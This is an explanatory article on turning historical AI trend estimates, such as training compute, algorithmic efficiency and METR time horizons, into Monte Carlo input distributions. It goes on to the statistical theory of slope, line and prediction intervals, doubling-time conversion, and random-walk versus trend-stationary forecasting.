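# Deriving input distributions from historical trend estimates in AI forecasting

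## How a past trend becomes an input to an AI forecast

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how fast they will improve, from measurable quantities such as the computation used to train a system. The future values of these quantities are uncertain, so forecasters give each one an input distribution, which is a range of possible values with a probability for each. Many forecasters derive this distribution by fitting a trend to past data. They use the fitted growth rate as the central value for the future and the statistical uncertainty of the fit as the spread around it.

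The practice depends on past trends being regular. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computation has grown relatively steadily for a decade or longer, which makes it possible to forecast by extrapolation. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, has also improved exponentially over the last decade.

### A small Monte Carlo model

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when developers will be able to train an AI system with a certain ability. The forecaster assumes that ability depends on effective compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, defines effective compute as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If better algorithms halve the computation that a given performance requires, every unit of computation counts double. The forecaster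 also assumes that the ability arrives once effective compute passes a threshold 5.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's level.

Two growth rates then fix the date. Let c be the growth of training computation and a the growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in orders of magnitude per year. Multiplying two quantities means adding their logarithms, so effective compute grows by c + a orders of magnitude a year, and the wait is

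T = 5.5 / (c + a) years.

With c = 0.7 and a = 0.4, the wait is five years.

A Monte Carlo model repeats this calculation thousands of times, drawing the inputs at random from their distributions each time. One run might draw c = 0.6 and a = 0.3, which gives a wait of 6.1 years. Another might draw c = 0.8 and a = 0.6, which gives 3.9 years. Forecasters usually report the share of runs that cross the threshold by a given year as the probability of crossing by that year. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which forecasts economically transformative AI, uses the same design with more parts.

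The width of an input distribution can matter as much as its centre. If c is fixed at 0.7 and a is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, nine runs in ten cross the threshold after 4.7 to 5.4 years, and fewer than one in a hundred cross within 4.5 years. Tripling the standard deviation to 0.15 while keeping the same mean widens the range to between 4.1 and 6.4 years. It also raises the share of runs that cross within 4.5 years more than twentyfold, to about one in five.

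Published models are sensitive in the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used 200,000 draws to study whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own progress with no growth in computing hardware or human staff. Acceleration occurred in 49% of all draws, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, more than knowing all five other inputs together. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is a share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of the event.

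### From data points to a growth rate

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. The logarithm of the quantity then rises by the same amount every year, and plotting it against time gives a straight line. To estimate a growth rate, a forecaster takes the base-10 logarithm of each data point and fits

log₁₀ y = k + g·t + e,

where t is the date in years, k is the starting level, e is the distance of a point from the line, and the slope g is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. The usual method, least squares, picks the k and g that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible.

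Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted such a line in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their y was the time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when an AI model has a 50% chance of completing it. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon thus grew by a factor of 3,300, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, in about six years. A line through those two points alone would climb by a little under 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. The line through all the leading models is slightly flatter, at 0.53 a year, and o3 lies above it.

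Growth rates are commonly given in orders of magnitude a year, as a yearly multiple, or as a doubling time. A rate of g orders of magnitude a year equals a yearly multiple of 10 to the power g and a doubling time of 0.301 divided by g years, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. For example, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year means growth of about 2.5 times a year, or a doubling every nine months. The table applies these conversions to the time horizon and to three trends from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated collection of growth estimates.

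| Quantity | Orders of magnitude per year | Yearly multiple | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 0.7 | 5 | 5.2 months |
| Time horizon of leading AI models, 2019–2025 | 0.53 | 3.4 | 207 days |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 0.17 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |

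Some economists use natural logarithms instead and report "log points" per year; dividing by 2.303 turns these into orders of magnitude.

The choice of unit affects the input distribution. Growth rates of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are evenly spaced, but the matching doubling times of 12, 9 and 7.2 months are not. A forecaster who draws doubling times from a symmetric bell curve therefore gets a different distribution of growth rates from one who draws growth rates from such a curve.

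### Sampling error and the step to the future

A fitted slope is an estimate from a limited number of noisy data points. Kwa and colleagues had 12 leading models and 170 tasks, and a different set of tasks would have produced somewhat different horizons and a different slope. To measure this uncertainty, called sampling error, they used the bootstrap, refitting the line to many samples redrawn from the data. They obtained a 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to a slope of 0.46 to 0.66 orders of magnitude a year. The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval produces a range that contains the fixed, unknown true value in 95% of repeated samples.

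The rate at which time horizons grew between 2019 and 2025 is fixed but unknown. Forecasters need the rate at which they will grow later, and they often use the estimate of the past rate in its place. If the fitted rate is 0.4 with a standard error (the standard deviation of the sampling error) of 0.05, they draw future rates from a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.05. This would be right if the growth rate were constant and the forecaster were uncertain about it only because of measurement error.

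A trend estimate can carry over directly into a forecast, as in Tadepalli's model. METR's updated data give a time-horizon doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. Expressed as growth rates, these figures are 1.93 log points a year, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36. Tadepalli uses the same centre and range for the log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) from which the model draws time-horizon growth. The model projects past rates forward on the assumption that the relation between research effort and progress stays constant.

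Kwa and colleagues similarly extrapolated their line to a horizon of one month of human work. Their 80% interval for the date ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030, but the date could fall as early as the start of 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. Their sensitivity analysis left out future changes in the trend and whether results on test tasks carry over to real work, two factors they judged "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty".

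### Why forecasters like trend-derived inputs

The main alternative to a fitted trend is a person's judgment, which other people cannot easily reproduce. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, the author's best guess is that the training computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold, but he says his answer might change from day to day. By contrast, anyone with the dataset and the code can refit a trend line, get the same interval, and check it again when new data arrive.

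In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the use of observable data as a strength of trend extrapolation. They also see an advantage in building models on computing trends, because forecasters then have to state assumptions that others can examine and debate. A modeller who derives an input from a trend also has less freedom to widen or shift the distribution to get the answer they want.

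Forecasters still have some freedom when they turn a past trend into an input. Tadepalli pooled four published estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to one and a sixth to each of the others. Those weights don't come from data, but readers can see them and try different ones.

### Five sources of uncertainty

Sampling error is one of five sources of uncertainty in using a past trend to forecast a future value. The others are future shocks, the choice of curve, breaks in the trend and the measurement gap.

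*Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield's (1998) review of how statisticians attach ranges to forecasts, notes that the effect of sampling error on those ranges shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. Chatfield expects this error to matter less than doubt about the form of the model. It can still be significant with fewer than about 50 observations, and many AI trends are estimated from far fewer.

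Future shocks are departures from the trend line that occur even when the line is right. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who knew the average rate exactly would still have been wrong about the level in mid-2024.

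Curve choice covers whether to fit a straight line and over which years. The choice of years changes the doubling time estimated from METR's updated data. A single line through 2019 to 2025 gives 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223. A line through the data since 2023 gives the 131 days that Tadepalli used, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161. The two intervals do not overlap. Each measures sampling error assuming its own line is right, so neither accounts for the possibility that the line is wrong.

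A trend break is a lasting change in the growth rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Projecting the 2023 rate over the next two years would have given a 36-fold rise, while the slower rate gives about a sixfold rise over the same period. More precise sales figures for 2023 would not have prevented this error. Sarma and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of extrapolation, which assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

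The measurement gap is the difference between what researchers measured and what the model requires. Tadepalli's model requires the rate at which AI systems get more research work out of each unit of computation. The four estimates in the pool instead measure the price of reaching a fixed score on a science test, the computation needed to train language models, the effect of swapping individual components in older model designs, and the computation needed to classify images. Their rates differ thirteenfold, from 0.09 to 1.17 log points a year. Time horizons have the same problem. For models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software repairs. They suspect that different ways of estimating human working time explain part of the difference.

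Statisticians have drawn up similar lists for forecasting in general. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) names four sources of uncertainty: random error, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the past data will continue. It omits the measurement gap, which is understandable because statisticians usually have data on the quantity they are forecasting. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) points out that a confidence interval usually covers only the uncertainty in the parameter estimates, which for a trend line means sampling error in the slope and starting level.

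If the five sources of uncertainty are independent, their variances add up, and sampling error's share of the total is its variance divided by the sum. In the small model above, a forecaster who uses a standard deviation of 0.05 when the true figure is 0.15 has captured one ninth of the variance. Evidence from outside AI suggests that such shortfalls are common. According to the R-bloggers post, ranges meant to contain 95% of later values may contain only 71% to 87% for one widely used family of forecasting models. Chatfield recounts a starker case, in which a statistician compared ten economic models for predicting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their ranges included the actual price. Only about 20% of the predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future within the selected model, which is normally the only part that an analyst counts.

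## Statistical theory: uncertainty about a growth rate and uncertainty about a future value

A forecaster who fits a straight line to past data can calculate three spreads: one for the growth rate, one for the line's value at a future date, and one for a single measurement made at that date. In the example below, the spread for a measurement ten years ahead is twice what it would be if only the growth rate were uncertain. If the forecaster uses the wrong spread in a Monte Carlo model, the error affects every run.

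Suppose researchers have measured some quantity once a year for 12 years. They take base-10 logarithms and fit a line with a slope of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which means a doubling every six months. The points scatter around the line with a residual standard deviation of 0.4, so a typical measurement differs from the line by a factor of about 2.5. Assume also that the errors are independent, so knowing that this year's measurement is above the line doesn't help predict next year's error. Shocks that accumulate from year to year need different formulas.

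### Three spreads from one line

Let n be the number of points, t̄ their average date, s the residual standard deviation, and S the sum of the squared distances of the dates from t̄. For yearly points numbered 1 to 12, t̄ is 6.5 and S is 143. The standard error of the slope is

SE(slope) = s / √S = 0.4 / √143 = 0.033.

Noisier data raise the standard error through s. More points and a longer record lower it through S. Length helps a great deal. For example, 24 yearly points instead of 12 would cut the standard error by almost two thirds.

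To get a 95% interval, the forecaster multiplies the standard error by 2.23, the value from Student's t distribution with n − 2 = 10 degrees of freedom. This is larger than the familiar 1.96 because s is estimated from only 12 points. The slope's interval is then 0.6 ± 0.075, or 0.53 to 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.9 to 5.4 months.

The standard error of the fitted line at a date t is

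SE(line) = s · √(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S).

The term 1/n represents uncertainty about the overall height of the line. The other term is the slope's error multiplied by the distance from the middle of the data. A least-squares line always passes through the average point, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point. Year 22, ten years after the last measurement, is 15.5 years from the middle. The standard error there is 0.4 · √(0.083 + 1.680) = 0.53, and the 95% interval is ±1.18 orders of magnitude.

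A new measurement at the same date has the standard error

SE(new measurement) = s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S).

The added 1 represents the scatter of the new measurement around the line. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on straight-line regression, explains the term by supposing that the true line is known exactly. Individual values would still fall above and below the line, however much data were added. In the example, the standard error is 0.66 and the 95% interval is ±1.48.

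The lesson illustrates the difference between confidence and prediction intervals with data on skin cancer mortality and latitude in 49 American states. At 40 degrees north, the 95% confidence interval for the average death rate runs from 145 to 156 per 10 million people. The 95% prediction interval for a single location at that latitude runs from 111 to 189.

The balance between the terms changes with the forecasting horizon. The table gives 95% intervals for the 12-point example, in orders of magnitude.

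| Years after the last point | Slope error alone | Height of the line | One new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.07 | ±0.55 | ±1.05 |
| 5 | ±0.37 | ±0.82 | ±1.21 |
| 10 | ±0.75 | ±1.18 | ±1.48 |
| 20 | ±1.49 | ±1.92 | ±2.11 |

Scatter accounts for about three quarters of the variance of a new measurement one year ahead, but by twenty years uncertainty in the slope accounts for about four fifths. At ten years, the three intervals extend by factors of roughly 6, 15 and 30 in either direction.

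### Which spread a model needs

A model that uses a lasting growth rate, as Tadepalli's does, needs only the standard error of the slope. The same is true when a rise is measured from the trend line's current value. If a threshold is six orders of magnitude above that value, whatever that value is, slopes of 0.67 and 0.53 give waits of 8.9 and 11.4 years.

The level in a given year is more uncertain than the rise, because the line's current height is also uncertain. At the last data point, the height has a 95% interval of ±0.48. The errors in height and slope also tend to have the same sign. The last point lies 5.5 years after the middle of the data, so a line that is too steep is usually already too high there, and its error keeps growing. Together, the two errors give the level in ten years an interval of ±1.18, compared with ±0.75 for the rise.

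Whether to add scatter to the uncertainty in the trend line depends on the quantity being forecast. *Making the Most of Statistical Analyses* (King, Tomz and Wittenberg, 2000) distinguishes "expected values", which include only the uncertainty in the estimates, from "predicted values", which also include the chance events that affect a single outcome. It recommends predicted values for an election result or next month's exchange rate, and expected values for an average effect. The size of the largest AI training run in a particular year is like an election result because it is a single outcome that one company's delay can shift. The general state of algorithmic efficiency is closer to an average, so the interval for the line is appropriate when efficiency is modeled as a smooth trend.

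Many AI forecasts ask for a date instead. Greenwell and Schubert Kabban (2014), in *investr*, a paper on software for this problem, describe the solution as a drawing. Plot the fitted line with its 95% band, draw a horizontal line at the threshold, and read off the dates where it meets the edges of the band. The dates also follow from a formula. Let D be the distance in years from the middle of the data to the date at which the fitted line reaches the threshold, q the multiplier 2.23, b the slope, and w the half-width of the slope's interval divided by the slope. The limits, again in years from the middle of the data, are

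[D ± (q·s/b) · √(D²/S + (1 − w²)/n)] / (1 − w²).

For a threshold that the fitted line reaches ten years after the last point, D is 15.5 and w is 0.124. The 95% interval for the crossing runs from 8.2 to 12.2 years after the last point. It extends further on the late side because lowering the slope by a given amount delays the crossing more than raising it by the same amount advances it. A common shortcut sets w to zero, which gives a symmetric interval of 8.0 to 12.0 years. The shortcut makes little difference here, but it always gives a finite interval, even when the data don't support one. Once w reaches 1, the interval for the slope includes zero, so the data no longer rule out that the line never reaches the threshold.

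The wait is 8.9 to 11.4 years for a target that moves up or down with the line's present height, and 8.2 to 12.2 years for a fixed target. The one-month time horizon in the forecast by Kwa and colleagues is a fixed target, so uncertainty about the present height of their line affects the forecast date.

### Too little spread and too much

A forecaster who needs a level but samples only the slope gets too narrow a distribution. In the example, the slope alone gives a range of ±0.75 at ten years. The intended coverage is 95%, but this range would contain the true height of the line only about 81% of the time and a new measurement about 71% of the time. The shortfall is worse at short horizons. At one year, the range is ±0.07, which would contain the height of the line less than a quarter of the time. The mistake is easy to make because published trends usually include an interval for the growth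 rate or doubling time but seldom one for the level.

The opposite mistake is to add the yearly scatter to a quantity that the model treats as a smooth underlying trend. At ten years this widens the interval from ±1.18 to ±1.48, which is about a quarter too wide. In a model that looks for the first crossing of a threshold, it also makes the estimated crossing date too early. Suppose a simulation moves along the line month by month, adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 each time, and stops as soon as the total passes the threshold. Even with the slope and height known exactly, more than half of the runs would stop at least eight months before the line itself reached the threshold, because a large enough noise value in any earlier month would end the run. Chatfield warns more generally that if a forecaster gives a separate 95% interval for each of several future values, the chance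 that at least one value falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%.

Some of the scatter may come from measurement error rather than changes in the quantity itself. METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, that is a standard error of about 0.27 orders of magnitude. If independent measurement errors of this size affected every point in the 12-point example, they would account for almost half of the residual variance. A forecaster should include these errors when predicting METR's next published figure but leave them out when predicting what AI systems can do, because an error in measuring a system doesn't change its ability.

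### Drawing the slope and the starting level together

A Monte Carlo model that projects future levels has to draw a slope and a starting level in each run. Drawing the two independently gives the wrong spread of future levels. Both estimates come from the same data, so their errors are related, since a steeper line through the same points has to start lower.

In the 12-point example, with year zero placed one year before the first measurement, the errors in the starting level and the slope have a correlation of −0.88. Drawing the starting level and slope independently would pair steep slopes with high starting levels, a combination the data make very unlikely. The resulting 95% interval for the line at the ten-year horizon would be ±1.73 instead of the correct ±1.18.

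Forecasters more often count time from the present. With year zero at the last measurement, the correlation becomes +0.85, and independent draws give ±0.89, which is too narrow. If the measurements ran from 2014 to 2025 and the forecaster fitted the line to calendar dates, the starting level would be the height of the line in the year 0, two thousand years before the first data point. Its standard error would be about 68 orders of magnitude, and independent draws would give an absurd interval of ±214 orders of magnitude for 2035.

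The remedy, set out by King and colleagues, is to draw the slope and starting level together from a bivariate normal distribution. Statistical software reports the variance-covariance matrix this requires, which contains the variance of each estimate and the covariance between them. The forecaster computes the future level from each pair and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. Joint draws give the same answer whichever year counts as zero. If the forecaster measures dates from the middle of the data, the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, so separate draws also work.

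King and colleagues justify the normal distribution for large samples, but 12 points is a small sample. Drawing the pair from a normal distribution with the estimated matrix would give ±1.04 for the line at ten years, which is too narrow. Drawing it from a bivariate t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom gives ±1.18.

### From growth rates to doubling times

Converting a growth rate into a doubling time changes the shape of the uncertainty, because dividing 0.301 by the slope stretches the low end of the slope's range and compresses the high end. In the example, the slope's interval is symmetric around 0.6, but the doubling time's interval extends 0.7 months below its central value of 6.0 months and 0.9 months above it.

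Converting the ends of a slope's interval is a sound way to get an interval for the doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) does this for several measures of AI growth, inserting the upper and lower limits of each fitted slope into the doubling-time formula. If both limits are positive, the new interval contains the true doubling time exactly when the original interval contains the true slope.

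Averages convert less reliably from growth rates to doubling times. *Quantitative analysis of tumor growth rate and changes in tumor marker level* (Mehrara, Forssell-Aronsson and colleagues, 2009) reports a simulation of two groups of 100 tumours with normally distributed growth rates. The groups grew by an average of 1.02% and 1.38% a day, a clear statistical difference, but their average doubling times were 66 and 63 days, which did not differ significantly. One tumour in the slower group was shrinking by 0.05% a day and contributed a "doubling time" of −1,412 days to its group's average. The reported run was chosen from several because it showed the contrast well, so its results may not be typical.

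Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers who divide one measured quantity by another, notes that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither a mean nor a variance. Some draws of the denominator are so close to zero, and the resulting ratios so large, that the average does not converge as draws are added. In the example, with 12 points and a slope 18 standard errors above zero, this has no practical effect, but it matters when the input distribution is wide. A growth rate with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.15 falls below zero in about four draws out of a thousand, and draws just above zero give doubling times of decades or more. The median doubling time is still nine months, and nine draws in ten fall between 5.6 and 24 months, but the average depends on a handful of extreme draws.

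Short records can make the interval for the doubling time unbounded. With five yearly points and the same slope of 0.6 and scatter of 0.4, the slope's 95% interval is 0.20 to 1.00, which corresponds to doubling times of 3.6 to 18 months. With four points, the slope's interval is −0.17 to 1.37, so the data are compatible with any doubling time above 2.6 months, with no growth, and with a decline with a halving time of 21 months or longer.

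An unbounded interval is awkward to publish, but any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can have actual coverage arbitrarily far below its stated confidence level, according to a theorem Franz cites. Reporting doubling times only when the interval is finite has the same defect. It is safer to draw growth rates and, if the model needs a doubling time, convert each draw at the end.

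A log-normal distribution avoids the problem because it excludes zero and negative growth rates, and its reciprocal is also log-normal. But a forecaster who uses it assumes that growth will continue, and needs a reason for that assumption other than the fit.

### One line for the past and the future

All three formulas assume that past and future data follow the same straight line. Penn State lists the conditions for using them: a linear relation, independent and normally distributed errors of constant variance, and a date within the range of the data. Normality matters more when predicting a new measurement than when estimating the height of the line. A forecast always violates the date condition because its date falls after the data end, so the formulas then hold only if the line continues.

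Past data provide little evidence about whether a growth trend will continue. Kwa and colleagues point out that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks very similar to exponential growth, and they found it essentially impossible to predict from their data when or whether time horizons would plateau. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same kind of data, fitted several curves that give similar values for the past but very different forecasts.

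Collecting more data narrows the intervals but doesn't test the assumption that growth will continue at the same rate. Suppose the researchers had measured their quantity every month for the same 12 years, with the same scatter and independent errors. The interval for the line ten years after the last point would shrink from ±1.18 to ±0.31 orders of magnitude. If growth then slowed from 0.6 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year just after the last measurement, the quantity would be two orders of magnitude below the forecast after those ten years. That is 0.8 orders of magnitude below the lower end of the interval from 12 points, and 1.7 below the lower end of the interval from 144.

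## Statistical theory: whether shocks to a trend fade or accumulate

The intervals in the 12-point example assume independent errors. Measurement errors can be independent from year to year, but many real departures from a trend persist. When researchers find an algorithm that halves the computation a task needs, they can still use it the following year, and later work builds on it. If every shock persists in this way, the 95% interval for a measurement ten years ahead can grow from ±1.48 orders of magnitude to about ±3.9.

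### Two models with the same average growth

In a trend-stationary model, shocks fade:

y(t) = a + b·t + e(t).

This is a straight line, where y(t) is the logarithm of the quantity, a is the starting level and b is the growth rate. In this simplest version, a departure e(t) from the line affects only one year.

In a difference-stationary model, shocks accumulate:

y(t) = y(t−1) + b + n(t).

Each year's level is the previous level plus the growth rate b plus a new shock n(t). The series has no tendency to return to a fixed trend line, so a shock moves every later value by the same amount. Statisticians also call this model a random walk with drift, where the drift is b.

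The trend-stationary forecast starts from the fitted line, and the random-walk forecast starts from the latest measurement. Suppose growth is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and the latest measurement is 0.4 above the line. Under the trend-stationary model, a measurement one year later should be back on the line, 0.2 above the latest one. The random-walk forecast adds the full 0.6 to the latest measurement, so it is 0.4 higher than the trend-stationary forecast in every future year. OpenAI's o3 was above the line that Kwa and colleagues fitted to time horizons, and later systems would be expected to keep that lead only under the random-walk model.

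The growth estimates differ too. Least squares uses every point, while the random-walk estimate is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last points because the values in between cancel. For METR's time horizons, the random-walk estimate is the slope of the line through GPT-2 and o3, which is slightly steeper than the least-squares line.

### How the random-walk error grows

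In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive the error of a random-walk forecast and test it on 53 technologies. Let the yearly shocks be independent and normally distributed with standard deviation K. Let m be the number of yearly changes used to estimate growth, and τ the number of years ahead.

Applying the random-walk equation τ times from the latest year T gives

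y(T+τ) = y(T) + b·τ + [n(T+1) + … + n(T+τ)].

The forecaster knows neither b nor the future shocks. The forecast therefore uses the estimate b̂ and sets the shocks to their average of zero, which gives y(T) + b̂·τ. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves

error = τ·(b − b̂) + [n(T+1) + … + n(T+τ)].

The estimate b̂ is an average of m changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which makes K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks have a total variance of K²τ. They are independent of the past shocks that affected b̂, so the two variances add up:

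Var(error) = K²·(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term inside the brackets represents accumulated shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. The τ²/m term represents error in estimating the growth rate, and it exceeds τ only when the horizon is longer than the record.

Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, compared how forecast error variance grows under the two models. When the forecaster knows the parameters, the variance grows in proportion to the horizon for a random walk and stays bounded for a trend-stationary series. When the forecaster has to estimate them, both variances grow with the square of the horizon, but the intervals can still differ in width. With 12 points, and with K and the scatter around the line both equal to 0.4, the random-walk interval at very long horizons is 3.6 times as wide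 as the trend-stationary one.

The forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same m changes. If K̂ is that estimate, the error divided by K̂·√(τ + τ²/m) follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

### The 12-point example as a random walk

Twelve yearly points give 11 yearly changes, so m = 11. With K = 0.4 and τ = 10, the variance is 0.16 · (10 + 100/11) = 3.05 and the standard deviation is 1.75. With the straight line's multiplier of 2.23, the 95% interval is ±3.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of nearly 8,000 in either direction, compared with 30 for the straight line.

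| Years after the last point | Straight line, one new measurement | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.05 | ±0.93 |
| 5 | ±1.21 | ±2.40 |
| 10 | ±1.48 | ±3.89 |
| 20 | ±2.11 | ±6.69 |

The value K = 0.4 is illustrative, but it makes the comparison fair. A line fitted to 12 points from a random walk with K = 0.4 would typically have a residual standard deviation of about 0.39, almost the same as the 0.4 in the straight-line example, so either process can produce similar scatter around a line.

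K varies widely across real technologies. Converted to base-10 logarithms, Farmer and Lafond's estimates are 0.10 for transistors, 0.14 for hard disks and 0.17 for DRAM memory chips. With K = 0.10, the ten-year interval would be only ±1.0. But costs that fall faster also tend to fluctuate more. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relation. Extending the curves to a growth rate of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which is faster than any technology in their data, gives K values of 0.28 and 0.46.

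### Shocks that last in part

Real shocks need not either vanish or last in full. To allow for correlation between neighbouring years, Farmer and Lafond write each yearly shock as

n(t) = v(t) + θ·v(t−1),

where the v are independent. A surprise v moves the level by v in its own year and by (1 + θ)·v from the next year on. A positive θ means that good years tend to follow good years. Yearly averages can produce this pattern by themselves, because averaging a random walk within each year makes neighbouring changes correlated. The error variance becomes

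K²/(1 + θ²) · {−2θ + [1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²]·(τ + τ²/m)}.

With θ = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. With θ = −1, the following year's change completely cancels each surprise, so the series is trend-stationary. The table still uses K = 0.4, m = 11 and τ = 10. The intervals are approximate because K is estimated from so few changes.

| θ | Share of a surprise that lasts | 95% interval at ten years |
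|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | ±1.5 |
| −0.5 | half | ±2.2 |
| 0 | all | ±3.9 |
| 0.63 | 1.63 times the original | ±5.2 |

The last row uses the value of θ that best matched the forecast errors in Farmer and Lafond's data. The ±1.5 in the top row is close to the straight-line result partly by coincidence, because K = 0.4 there implies a scatter around the line of only 0.28.

### The dispute over economic data

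Economists have argued since the 1980s about which model describes national output, prices and employment. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, examined 14 US series and concluded that most were difference-stationary, with the unemployment rate the clear exception. If output is difference-stationary, a recession lowers it permanently rather than pushing it temporarily below its trend.

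The evidence came from unit-root tests, which estimate how much of a departure from trend survives into the next period. Their starting hypothesis is that the whole departure survives, which statisticians call a unit root, and they reject it only if the estimate is far enough below 100%. If a test doesn't reject the hypothesis, that is weak evidence that shocks accumulate, because there may be too little data.

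Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that a trend break can also mislead the tests. If a series fluctuates around a line that shifts once, standard tests cannot reject the hypothesis that shocks accumulate (a unit root), however long the record. The shift never reverses, so a test that assumes one unbroken line treats it as a lasting shock. After allowing for a drop in level in 1929, Perron could reject a unit root for 11 of the 14 series. He could also reject one for postwar US output after allowing for slower growth following the 1973 oil shock.

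This conclusion requires treating 1929 and 1973 as outside events instead of large draws from the same distribution as other shocks. Zivot and Andrews dispute that assumption in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*. The assumption matters even more in forecasting than in describing the past, because a forecaster who removes two large, lasting shocks from the record and then projects an unbroken line assumes that no similar shock will come.

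In *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, Rudebusch (1992) re-examined Nelson and Plosser's evidence and found that the competing models imply very different persistence for many of the series, yet unit-root tests cannot tell them apart. These tests have low power, meaning that they seldom reject a unit root even when shocks fade. If 90% of a departure from trend survives each year, about half of it remains after six and a half years, so a 12-year record covers fewer than two half-lives.

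The 12-point example has the same difficulty even when shocks fade at once. Each yearly change should then have a correlation of −0.5 with the next, because a high year makes one change large and the following one small. In a random walk the correlation is zero. With 11 changes, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.3, so the two predictions are less than two standard errors apart. Farmer and Lafond judge most of their technology series, which often have only 15 or 20 points, much too short for unit-root tests to work.

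### Fitting the wrong model

In *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, Clements and Hendry (2000) simulated 100-point series from a random walk and from a trend-stationary model, then fitted both models to each series. The reported standard error of the growth rate was about 12 times too small when they fitted a line to a random walk, and about ten times too large when they fitted a random walk to a trend-stationary series. These factors are roughly the square root of the number of points, so they are smaller for short series. For example, in a 12-point random walk, the slope of a fitted line has a true standard error of 0.13, nearly four times the reported 0.033.

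With a short series, a wrong model can forecast better than the correct one. In another of Clements and Hendry's simulations, 90% of each departure from a straight line survived into the next period. With fewer than 50 observations, a random walk with one estimated parameter gave better forecasts than the correct model, which had three. Conversely, when only a tenth of each shock lasted, a straight line gave better forecasts than the correct difference-stationary model in samples of under 100 observations.

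They also compared the models on UK national income from 1870 to 1993. The straight line's 95% intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The straight line was the least accurate of four models for forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Beyond 50 years it was more accurate than the random walk, but there were few forecasts to judge by.

Trend breaks are a practical reason to prefer the random walk. A random walk forecast starts from the latest observation, so it adjusts to a shift in level immediately, while a line fitted to the whole record stays inaccurate for years.

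### Forecasts that average over the possibilities

Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, avoid choosing a single model. They describe the persistence of a growth rate with a number d. At d = 0, growth fluctuates around a fixed average and the level is a random walk. At d = 1, the growth rate wanders without returning to an average. Between d = 0 and d = −1, the level partly returns to a trend, and at d = −1, the pure trend-stationary case, it returns fully. Müller and Watson allow values from −0.4 to 1, which excludes the pure trend-stationary case.

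Müller and Watson's method makes a forecast for each value of d and averages the forecasts, giving more weight to values that fit the data better. The average alone can be overconfident, and for some kinds of persistence its 90% intervals would contain only 81% of outcomes. Müller and Watson therefore widen the intervals until they reach the stated coverage for every pattern of persistence they consider.

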